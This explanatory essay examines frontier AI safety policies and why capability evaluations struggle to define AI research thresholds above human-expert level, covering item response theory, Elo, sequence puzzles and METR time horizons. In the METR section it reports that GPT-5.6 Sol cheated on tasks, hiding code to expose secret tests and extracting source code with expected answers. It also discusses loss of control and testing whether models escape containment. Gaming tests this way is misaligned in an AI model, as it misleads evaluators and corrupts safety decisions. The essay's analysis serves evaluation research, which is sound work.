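# Why capability evaluations cannot define thresholds above human-expert AI research

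## Capability thresholds and the tests that trigger them

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a system's developer must have stronger safeguards in place. The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish their thresholds in documents usually called frontier safety policies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy.

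The most relevant of those developers here are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). All three have thresholds for help with biological weapons and for AI research and development (AI R&D). OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for cyberattacks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into four activities: generating and ranking research ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results.

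The worry about an AI system that does AI research well is mostly about speed, since the system is not itself a weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that a major acceleration could bring new abilities and risks faster than the company's oversight could find and contain them, and that people might lose control of the system as a result. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that faster AI research could make every other danger on the company's list arrive very quickly.

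### How a threshold works

A simple example is OpenAI's first threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which a model reaches if it can give a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI tests for this ability with tasks from five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release. If the model has the ability, OpenAI must protect it against theft during development and add safeguards against misuse before outside users get access.

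An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, stated the rule most plainly. Anthropic could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough from the next threshold, or if it had passed the threshold and the required safeguards were in place. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. A company that does not know whether its model has the ability cannot claim to be far from the threshold, so it has to act as if the model has it. OpenAI faced this situation in August 2026, when it concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities, the higher of its two levels, in a coming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the preliminary evidence about Astra as one reason for strengthening safeguards throughout training.

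Test scores inform these decisions but do not settle them. OpenAI first runs automated tests on each model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that the company chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the actual capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper work such as probing by outside experts. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a safety margin through "alert thresholds", which are meant to signal that a model might reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches an alert threshold but still seems far from the dangerous level, Google DeepMind may simply move the alert threshold.

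Anthropic has moved further from fixed tests. In October 2024 it stopped specifying evaluations in advance, because they might miss new risks or prove too cautious. Instead, it began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds, which concerns automating entry-level research work. But it added that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

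### Baselines, reference solutions and saturation

Capability evaluations test what an AI system can do and are used to decide whether it has reached a threshold. Many of them rely on human performance and on answers that somebody already has.

A test might consist of 100 programs for training AI models, each with a fault that an engineer planted. The engineer keeps a repaired copy of each program as the reference solution, a known good answer against which a grader checks each attempt. Twenty experienced engineers then work through the set and repair 70 programs on average. This average is the human baseline, the measured human performance on the same task to which the AI's score is compared. On this evidence, a model that repairs 70 programs does about as well as the engineers, while one that repairs 20 is well short of them.

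Suppose the next model repairs 98 of the 100 programs and the one after it repairs 99. The test is now saturated, meaning that top systems score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate them or rule anything out. The newest model could be slightly or enormously better than its predecessor, and nobody could tell which from these scores.

Even when a test is unsaturated, its score may not show whether a model has crossed a threshold. The score may be too low because the testers failed to elicit the model's best performance, which is why OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. A good score can also overstate the model's capability. Chan and colleagues point out that current benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) mainly cover software engineering and largely leave out choosing research ideas, and that it is unclear how directly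 better scores lead to more output inside a real company.

### The highest thresholds for AI research

Anthropic's wording has changed repeatedly in 2026. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, effective 8 July, "Automated R&D in key domains" is the last row in the table of thresholds, and either of two conditions is enough to meet it. One is that the company's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two parts:

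- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in aggregate AI capabilities. The doubling has to hold against the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research, and also against the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling (as opposed to more staff or more computing power, say), so that a continuation of the trend would probably bring still more acceleration.

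The phrase "or expects" mattered when Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026) quotes the company as relying on what it expects from future models.

Version 3.0, from February, had used shorter wording that described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that aggregate AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In version 3.1, effective 2 April, Anthropic made clear that it meant the pace of aggregate capabilities.

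The company called this a clarification that did not significantly change the policy, but the two readings differ greatly. Anthropic gives an example in a footnote to the July text. If developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms in an ordinary year, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, and because the growth compounds, the result is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

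Anthropic's figures can be extended to a case in which AI tools double every researcher's productivity. If we generously assume that this doubles the pace of algorithmic progress while computing power grows as before, algorithms improve 9-fold over the year and computing power grows 3-fold, for a total of 27-fold. That is a year and a half of ordinary progress in one year, well short of the threshold. To reach 81-fold with the same computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. So a company could truthfully report that AI had doubled its researchers' productivity and still be below the threshold. The assumption may well be too generous, since, as Anthropic notes, doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

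The July revision also covers the case where overall progress is constant or slowing, but Anthropic estimates that it would be far slower without advanced AI tools. Anthropic says this would not cross the threshold, because if other factors keep cancelling out the AI-driven speed-up, there is a strong argument for expecting the trend to continue rather than steepen. This fits the threshold's purpose, which is to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. But it also means that AI could do most of a company's research without triggering the acceleration condition, as long as something else, such as a chip shortage, held progress back by a similar amount. Only the condition about replacing the whole research staff could then be triggered. In the same changelog, Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

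OpenAI has kept its top level unchanged for longer. The text dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework defines the "Critical" level for self-improvement as fully automated AI R&D and gives two indicators of it. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is completing a generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

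The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes two objections to the lagging indicator that seem right. Requiring fivefold speed over several months would let roughly three years' worth of progress accumulate before the indicator triggers, and OpenAI has not defined what counts as a generational improvement. OpenAI could reply that the leading indicator exists to give earlier warning. But the table that sets the threshold gives no task or score for "superhuman", so it is hard to know when that warning would come.

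Google DeepMind's framework, revised in April 2026, has two levels for AI research. A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" when developers have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress is therefore "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The framework does not quantify "substantially". A model reaches "ML R&D automation level 1" when it could take over all the work of any Google research team that tries to make AI more capable, at roughly comparable cost. According to FutureSearch (2026), the documentation for the company's Gemini 4 Argon model lists both levels as not reached.

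For these levels, Google DeepMind may consider its own record of speeding up research as well as tests. This makes sense because an outsider might work harder than the company to draw a dangerous weapons ability out of a model, but no outsider is likely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does.

### Where the levels stop

Some thresholds compare the AI's ability with that of people. Others describe uplift, meaning how much more a person or team gets done with AI than without it. The rest describe the rate of AI progress.

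| Developer | Threshold | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace the entire research staff | Ability compared with humans |
| Anthropic | Twice the rate of progress, plausibly owing in large part to automation | Rate of progress |
| OpenAI, Critical | Superhuman research-scientist agent | Ability compared with humans |
| OpenAI, Critical | A generation of improvement in a fifth of the 2024 time | Rate of progress |
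| OpenAI, High | As if every researcher had a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Uplift |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Could replace any team that works on AI capabilities | Ability compared with humans |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Progress well above historical rates | Rate of progress |

Uplift appears in the table only at OpenAI's lower level, and it is also the reading that Anthropic turned down in April.

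None of these thresholds is followed by a higher one. Google DeepMind's labels end in "level 1", but there is no level 2. It recommends exceptional security for the automation level because a model at that level could quickly lead to "potentially superhuman AI systems", but it sets no threshold for such systems. In April it added a level to this part of the framework for models capable of evading basic oversight, which is below the existing levels. Anthropic likewise suggests that it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with lighter safeguards. It had committed to defining the tests for each new safety level by the time it had built models at the previous level. It dropped that commitment in March 2025, saying that capability thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels.

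The gap is easier to explain for thresholds that compare AI with people than for thresholds based on rates of progress. Comparisons with people have a natural limit, because a company whose AI can replace all of its researchers has none left to compare it with. OpenAI's term "superhuman" goes past that limit, but it doesn't distinguish an agent slightly better than the best scientist from one vastly better. Rates of progress have no such limit. OpenAI's factor of five is already higher than Anthropic's factor of two, and a company could set a threshold at ten.

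Nobody has written down what more a developer would have to do at a tenfold speedup in AI progress than at a fivefold one. The companies are vague about this even for the levels they have defined. OpenAI promises to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but its framework does not yet say what those safeguards are. Anthropic now regards a fixed list of controls for future levels as too rigid. It recommends instead that developers make a strong argument that the risk is under control, and it says that it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. A measured speed of AI progress would be a threshold only if reaching it required different safeguards.

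Could a developer define a level of AI research ability, above matching or replacing its own experts, that would call for additional safeguards? If tests with human baselines and reference solutions cannot show that a system has reached that level, what other evidence could?

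## What a test can show above the best human

The argument that no test can define a higher threshold rests on what people contribute to testing. It has six steps:

1. To show that a system is below a threshold, an evaluation needs tasks that a system at the threshold would pass and a weaker one would probably fail.
2. Evaluators learn how hard a task is mainly from how well people do on it.
3. They score attempts against an answer that a person supplied, or ask a person to judge them.
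4. They learn what a score implies outside the test from what people with the same score can do.
5. Above the level of the best experts, nobody passes the tasks, so people can no longer provide the difficulty, the answers or the link to the outside world.
6. Therefore no capability evaluation can define a threshold above that level.

Evaluators do depend on people in these ways. The argument's weak point is the move from the fifth step to the sixth, because something other than people might do the same jobs. It helps to look at what goes wrong when each job isn't done.

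Suppose a company writes 50 research problems that its best scientists can't solve, and its newest model solves none of them. The problems might be slightly too hard for the scientists or too hard for any AI that will ever be built, so a score of zero doesn't place the model below any particular level. Evaluators normally avoid this ambiguity with a human baseline. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, recruited 24 experienced researchers, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best human attempt as the baseline.

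A grader who has no reference solution and cannot follow an attempt has little to judge it by except how convincing it sounds. They will sometimes reward a mistake that is well presented, or mark down a correct result because it looks odd.

The link between a test score and real-world effects is easy to overlook and probably matters most. If a model completes tasks that take an expert a week, its developer can consider what a thousand such experts would do and whether the company's security would hold against them. If a model scores 40 percent above the best scientist on some test, the developer has no human equivalent to reason from. The extra 40 percent might halve the time to the next model or shorten it by a day.

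Even at human level, test scores correspond only loosely to human ability. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that "human-level" scores are often based on unrepresentative groups of people, mostly in rich Western countries. Tests of AI research ability have a similar problem, because a few dozen paid testers have to stand in for a leading company's best staff.

### Why a perfect score sets no upper limit

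Psychologists developed item response theory to analyse how people do on tests, and AI evaluators have adopted it. The theory gives each system an ability, θ, and each test item a difficulty, b, on the same scale. In the simplest version, which *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) sets out, the chance that a system passes an item is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A system therefore has a 50% chance of succeeding on an item whose difficulty equals its ability. As its ability rises further above the difficulty, that chance approaches 100%.

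Imagine ten items, all at difficulty 3, and a system that passes every one. If the items are independent, the probability of this result is the chance for a single item raised to the tenth power:

| Ability θ | Chance of passing one item | Chance of passing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.993 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 0.9999 | 0.999 |

The perfect score is good evidence against low abilities, since a system at ability 4 would achieve it only about once in 23 attempts. But it barely distinguishes between high abilities. A system at 12 is only 7 percent more likely to achieve it than one at 8, and the likelihood keeps rising with θ, so the best-fitting ability is infinite. A perfect score therefore sets a lower bound on ability but no upper bound, which a developer needs to show that the model is below the threshold.

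Adding more items of the same difficulty helps, but slowly. A system at ability 8 fails about one such item in 150, so testers would need roughly 450 items for a 95 percent chance of seeing it fail at least once. If the answer key also has one mistake in 150, a far stronger system will lose just as many points, and the difference between the two will be very hard to see. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found less crowding at the top of benchmarks with more items. It rated 29 of the 60 benchmarks studied as highly saturated, but stresses that reaching human level is not the same as saturation, since a test may still separate systems above that point.

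Making the items harder works much better than adding more of them. On items of difficulty 10, a system at ability 8 passes about one in eight and a system at ability 12 passes about seven in eight, so ten such items would usually be enough to tell them apart.

It is hard to know that the difficulty is 10, because evaluators usually estimate difficulty from results. Some of the work that *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reviews took it directly from human performance. If nobody has ever passed an item, the mathematics of the perfect score applies in reverse, and the failures set a minimum difficulty but no maximum. For example, the likelihood that ten people at ability 3 all fail an item is 0.28 if its difficulty is 5, 0.94 if it is 8 and 0.999 if it is 12. Hernández-Orallo (2026) likewise argues in *Artificiality's First Exam* that item response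 theory in general cannot anticipate the difficulty of an item that nobody has solved.

*Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that ability in this theory is a parameter of a chosen statistical model, so its value depends on that model. In versions where some items separate strong from weak systems more sharply than others, two systems with the same accuracy can receive different ability scores. Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so an ability of 12 has no meaning apart from the items and systems it is compared with.

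A developer could still use evidence from outside the test to argue that a model's ability is below some ceiling. If each recent model gained about one unit of ability over the last, a jump from 4 to 12 would be surprising, whatever the test score. This argument is reasonable when progress is steady. But thresholds for AI research exist to detect when progress departs from its old trend, so a developer who relies on that trend here assumes much of what they need to prove.

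### The chess objection

Chess is the best-known example of measuring ability above the best human's. Engines such as Stockfish are far stronger than any person, and their developers can still tell which is better by playing versions against each other.

Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference D between two ratings predicts the result of a match. The stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

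1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In the Elo formula, a 400-point advantage gives a player an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. The formula is the item response curve in different units, with an opponent in place of a test item.

Suppose a human champion is rated 2,850. An engine that averages 0.91 points per game against the champion is rated 3,250, and a second engine that averages 0.91 against the first is rated 3,650. The formula predicts that the champion would get about one draw in every fifty games against the second engine, but they don't need to play each other to establish the ratings. The scale can extend past the human range because each engine has an opponent near its own strength and the rules of the game determine who won.

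AI researchers could make the same kind of comparison on any problem whose results can be scored with a number. For example, they could give two systems the same data and computing budget, ask each for a recipe for training a model, and test which model predicts unseen text better, all without knowing the best possible recipe.

If one system wins every contest, this method again gives a lower bound on its rating but no upper bound. Testers can get around this by handicapping the system, for instance by having it compete against a copy of itself that has less time to think. Chess also has a maximum level of skill, since nobody can beat a perfect player, but that limit may not matter much for research.

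Chess therefore shows that ability above human level can be measured, but it is much less help in setting a threshold. A rating gap reflects how reliably one system beats another, not by how much. A system whose training recipes are always 1 percent cheaper than its rival's would win every contest on cost and earn a much higher rating, while barely changing AI progress. Its win record would be the same if its recipes were always ten times cheaper, but the consequences would be enormous.

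A company could still attach duties to ratings, for example by promising a new assessment of any model rated 400 points above the last one it fully assessed. This would usefully flag when an assessment was needed, but the assessors would still have to work out what a system of that strength could do and which controls would work on it. They could look at what earlier systems did once they were in use, but that record covers only systems up to the highest rating reached so far.

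### Stretching the human scale

One way to keep the link to the outside world is to extend the human scale upward, so that a level far above any person is still defined in human terms. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, does this for AI research. It starts from a "superhuman AI researcher", which can do the job of the best human researcher 30 times faster and in 30 times as many copies as the company has human researchers. Above it is a "superintelligent AI researcher". On a logarithmic scale, the gap in skill between the two is twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its top one. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) kept this factor of two.

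If the top researcher's skill is worth four times the median researcher's, the gap between them is two doublings. The superintelligent researcher is twice that far above the top researcher, or four doublings, so its skill is worth 16 times the top researcher's and 64 times the median's. The multiple over the top researcher is the square of the ratio between top and median. That ratio is hard to measure, and an error of a factor of two in it changes the threshold by a factor of four. If the ratio is 3, the threshold is 9 times the top researcher's skill, and if it is 6, the threshold is 36 times.

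Kokotajlo and Lifland do estimate that, at this level, algorithmic progress would run at 250 times the speed humans could manage alone, compared with 25 times for the superhuman researcher. A chess rating implies no such consequence. But the estimates rest heavily on intuitive judgement, as they acknowledge, and nobody has a test on which a system could score 16 times the best researcher. Forecasters can work with a level like this because they only need to put probabilities on when it will arrive, but a company deciding whether a particular model has reached it needs something to observe.

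The AI Futures Project expects problems with the time horizon, a human-based scale that evaluators already use. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. In the December 2025 update, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring time horizons by 2027, because human baselines become exponentially more expensive as tasks get longer. The group also expects AI systems to eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which would make their time horizons infinite. The measure could then no longer distinguish between those systems, even if somebody paid for the baselines.

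The "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) scale that Morris (2023) and others at Google DeepMind proposed also cannot distinguish between systems that outperform every human. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, a system is "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms 100 percent of humans. Percentiles end there, so the scale has no higher level. Some narrow systems have already reached the top level. The version of the scale in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists Stockfish as superhuman, and any stronger version of Stockfish would be placed at the same level.

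A more recent Google DeepMind paper, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), compares AI with large groups of people. Genewein and colleagues point out that human performance is not a fixed standard, because people become more capable with better tools. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one first. The paper therefore limits the humans in its comparison to the technology of 2010. To count as artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system must at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with that technology.

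Fixing a date keeps the baseline constant, as when OpenAI compares progress with 2024, but nobody can run the human side of this comparison. Past research is a partial substitute. Thousands of people spent the 2010s on certain problems, and a tester could ask a system to redo their work starting from what was known in 2010. However, current models' training data already includes the results.

Genewein and colleagues also consider defining a system as superintelligent if it performs as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. This definition looks easier to test, but they decide against it, partly because it could set the bar much higher. Evaluators could in principle make this comparison at any level of ability. However, it would identify only the point where human help stops adding anything, and every stronger system would give the same result.

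Another option is to require a statistically clear lead over experts. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) includes such a lead among its conditions for superintelligence. The system's average advantage over groups of experts, divided by the standard error, must reach a set value, for example 2. But the standard error shrinks as testers add tasks. Suppose a system leads by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks. The ratio is 0.5 with 25 tasks, so the system fails, but it rises to 2 with 400 tasks, so the system passes, although neither the system nor its average lead has changed. The ratio measures how sure testers can be that a lead exists, whereas a threshold would need to be based on the lead's size.

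### Difficulty without people

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human baselines have little to do with how systems become superhuman, and that evaluators should drop them and measure how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. The Legg-Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues take as an inspiration, offers an absolute scale in theory. It is a system's average performance on all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no general procedure can find how simple each task is.

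Hernández-Orallo has built something more practical, a test made of sequence puzzles. It is probably the strongest evidence that a test can do without human solvers. An inexpensive, medium-sized AI model generates a rule, such as "the first letter of the chemical symbol of each atomic element", and writes out the sequence: H, H, L, B, B, C... The system under test is given the beginning and has to produce the next five terms. Nobody has to solve the puzzle to get the answer, because the sequence was generated from the rule. Similarly, anyone with a calculator can multiply two large prime numbers and ask someone else to find the factors.

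A puzzle must have one clearly best continuation. The series a, b, b, c, c would fail because two rules that are about equally simple give different next letters. The next letter is c if each letter appears as many times as its position in the alphabet, and d if every letter after a appears twice.

The difficulty is a property of the puzzle and is measured in bits. It is the sum of the information content of the smallest hint that lets a small "reference model" continue the sequence correctly and the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model uses to do so. If the hint carries 20 bits and the model uses 1,024 tokens, the difficulty is 20 + 10 = 30 bits. This corresponds to a systematic search of up to 2^30 (about a billion) steps, and each further bit doubles that maximum.

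Of 151 puzzles, 51 passed all the checks with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference model. Hernández-Orallo gave these 51 to twelve AI models. Success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79 for the twelve together. The models' estimated abilities also correlated well with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve, the fitted success rate drops below one third at a difficulty of about 190 bits, and the hardest puzzle is 380 bits. Qwen3-14B, a much weaker model, had therefore apparently set and graded puzzles hard enough to test systems well beyond GPT-5.6 Sol.

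The test may have less room above the best human than it appears to. Hernández-Orallo calls this room "bounded and sparse", and its size depends heavily on the reference model. With Phi-4, another small model, it runs only from 178 to 187 bits. With Qwen3-8B there is none, because the fitted curve reaches one third only beyond the hardest puzzle. The difficulty figures are also upper limits, since an undiscovered hint might give a lower one. A system could also excel at continuing sequences without being very good at research.

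Still, the examiner had answers to these puzzles and an estimate of their difficulty before any person or leading model had solved them, so neither the answers nor the estimate has to come from human performance. But nobody has connected the bits to a danger, so it is unclear what a developer should do about a model that reaches 250 bits.

### Checking an answer and finding one

The sequence puzzles work because they are easy to set and check but hard to solve. Some AI research tasks are like this too, so the grader can be far less capable than the system being tested. A computer program can verify every step of a formal proof that no mathematician could have found. If a system writes code that is supposed to train a model in half the time, a tester can run the code and time it. A fault that an engineer plants in a training program in a minute may take a week to find.

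Much other research is harder to check. Kokotajlo and Lifland contrast coding, where an evaluator can see whether the code passes its test cases, with research, where the evaluator has to judge whether the work contributes substantially to the field. In one of their examples, an evaluator asks a system whose knowledge ends six months ago to predict the most promising breakthroughs since then. To grade the answers, somebody has to decide which recent breakthroughs are promising, and that may not be clear for years.

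Checking an answer sometimes takes more work than finding it. A researcher might need only an afternoon to think of a change to how a company trains its largest models, but testing it at full scale could take months and a large share of the company's computers. A small trial might not predict the outcome. Judging whether a system has chosen the best of five research directions is even harder, because a full check means pursuing all five.

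When a task has no known answer, evaluators often use an expert's answer instead. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes a project in which only some steps had known answers. For steps such as tracking body movements, there were correct labels, and the evaluators could compare both the AI agent and the scientist with them. For others, such as statistical comparisons, they used the scientist's solution as the reference and measured how far the agent's solution deviated from it. This is a sensible way to find out whether a scientist could trust the agent's solution in place of their own, but it can penalise an agent for finding a better analysis than the scientist's, which is the ability that a test above expert level is meant to detect.

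AI graders do not remove the problem. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compares possible AI judges for a dental hygiene coach and states that, without a human expert, the screening cannot establish whether any of them is correct. The plan is to compare the AI judge's decisions with those of experts, who can also be wrong. If the work is beyond the experts too, several AI judges might agree because they are all correct or because they share a blind spot.

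### The strong and the weak thesis

Tests can measure AI research ability above the level of the best human wherever systems can compete under a rule that picks the winner, a machine can check the result, or an examiner can build a problem backwards from its answer. Parts of AI research, especially the engineering, meet at least one of these conditions. The strong thesis that nobody can measure ability above that level is closer to the truth for choosing research directions, where graders have to rely on expert opinion or wait for results.

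The weak thesis, that a score above human level does not on its own settle which safeguards a developer needs, is much harder to refute. Ratings and puzzle difficulties can replace people in setting difficulty and supplying answers, but they don't show what a system at a given level could do to the world or how fast it would improve its successors.

One partial exception is to test a safeguard directly, for instance by asking a model to break out of the secure computer that contains it. An escape shows that the safeguard is too weak, with no need for a human baseline, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it is strong enough, because the model may not have used its full ability and the next model may succeed. Such tests also don't address the main worry about automated AI research, which is its speed. To measure that, a developer has to look at how much faster the research itself goes with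 AI.

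## Tests scored against human experts

Engineering is the easiest part of AI research to score automatically. The best-known test of it is RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024. It has seven tasks, which METR calls environments. One is to speed up a program that runs on a graphics chip. Another is to build a good small language model that uses neither division nor exponentials, and a third is to work out the best settings for a training run that is too expensive to try out.

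Each environment has a working but mediocre starting solution and a strong reference solution. Results come in different units, such as seconds or percentages, so METR puts them on a common scale:

normalised score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

Suppose the starting program solves 20 percent of a set of problems and the reference solution solves 60 percent. An attempt that solves 50 percent then scores 30/40, or 0.75. One that solves 80 percent scores 1.5, because scores can exceed the reference solution's score of 1.

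For the human baseline, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. About four in five attempts improved on the starting solution, and 24 percent matched or beat the reference. That is a good spread for a test because a score is informative both for models weaker than most of the experts and for models as good as the best of them.

METR then compared the experts with AI agents, which are models with software that lets them run code and use tools. Both sides got the same total time, which they could split across several attempts, keeping the best result. With two hours, the best agent of 2024 scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, they scored about twice as high as the agent. However, one agent wrote a faster graphics-chip program than any of the experts did.

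In 2024, the RE-Bench results were useful evidence that models were below the AI research thresholds. A system that falls behind experts within a working day, on well-defined tasks with automatic scoring, is unlikely to replace a research staff whose projects last for months. But beating the experts on RE-Bench would not show that a system could replace that staff, because it might still choose its projects badly or struggle with work that nobody has turned into a well-defined task.

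Experts probably no longer outperform AI at eight hours. METR later included RE-Bench in a larger suite, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) is more likely than not to succeed at tasks in that suite that take a person eight hours.

### From task length to time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR combined RE-Bench, the broader HCAST set of software tasks, and 66 shorter tasks into a larger suite to place models on a single scale of task length. The paper introduced the scale's unit, the time horizon. The tasks take people from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

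METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled contractors attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of 4 and 9 hours count as 6 hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
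4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

If t is the human time for a task and h is the agent's horizon, the curve has the form

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With b = 1 and a horizon of two hours, the agent has a 67 percent chance at a one-hour task, 33 percent at a four-hour task and 20 percent at an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is half an hour.

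This is the item response curve again, with the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty. METR can therefore estimate how hard a task is without seeing which models pass it. But a person must be able to finish the task, so the scale can't include problems nobody has solved.

A two-hour horizon is also less impressive than it sounds. METR stresses that the contractors, who have about five years' experience on average, come to each task without context, so they work more like new hires than like colleagues who know the project. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The kind of task matters even more. METR (2026) notes that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software,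 and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

### Where the scale runs out

METR can locate the 50 percent point accurately only if the suite has many tasks on both sides of it. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31.

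The new tasks at first made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound of the 95 percent confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times, with an estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes and an upper bound of about 12 hours. Three weeks later METR added Opus 4.6, which succeeded at over 80 percent of the suite. Its estimated horizon is about 12 hours and its upper bound is 60 hours, or five times the estimate, which is a higher ratio than Opus 4.5 had before the new tasks.

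When a model fails so few tasks, each one strongly affects the result, and so does any error in the human time recorded for it. If experts estimate that a task takes 16 hours but it actually takes four, a model that passes appears able to do 16-hour tasks. METR (2026) thinks that correcting such errors might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, but it can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

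The evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June went worse. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. It hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, for instance, and in another task it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) worked out the horizon for three ways of treating these attempts:

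| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

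Marking a cheat as a failure is sensible if the aim is to credit a model only with what it has shown it can do. But a safety decision requires an upper limit on what the model might be able to do, and a model that took a shortcut may well have been able to solve the task honestly. The standard method gives the lowest of the three horizons, so it is the least cautious choice for ruling out that a model has reached a threshold.

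METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may be right, but it depends on the trend continuing and on figures from the company under evaluation. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could support its finding of low risk with a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. METR warns readers not to treat the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as robust oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information.

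### The price of longer tasks

METR could build longer tasks, and says it is working on raising the ceiling. Timing two expert attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours of work, more than five times what RE-Bench needed.

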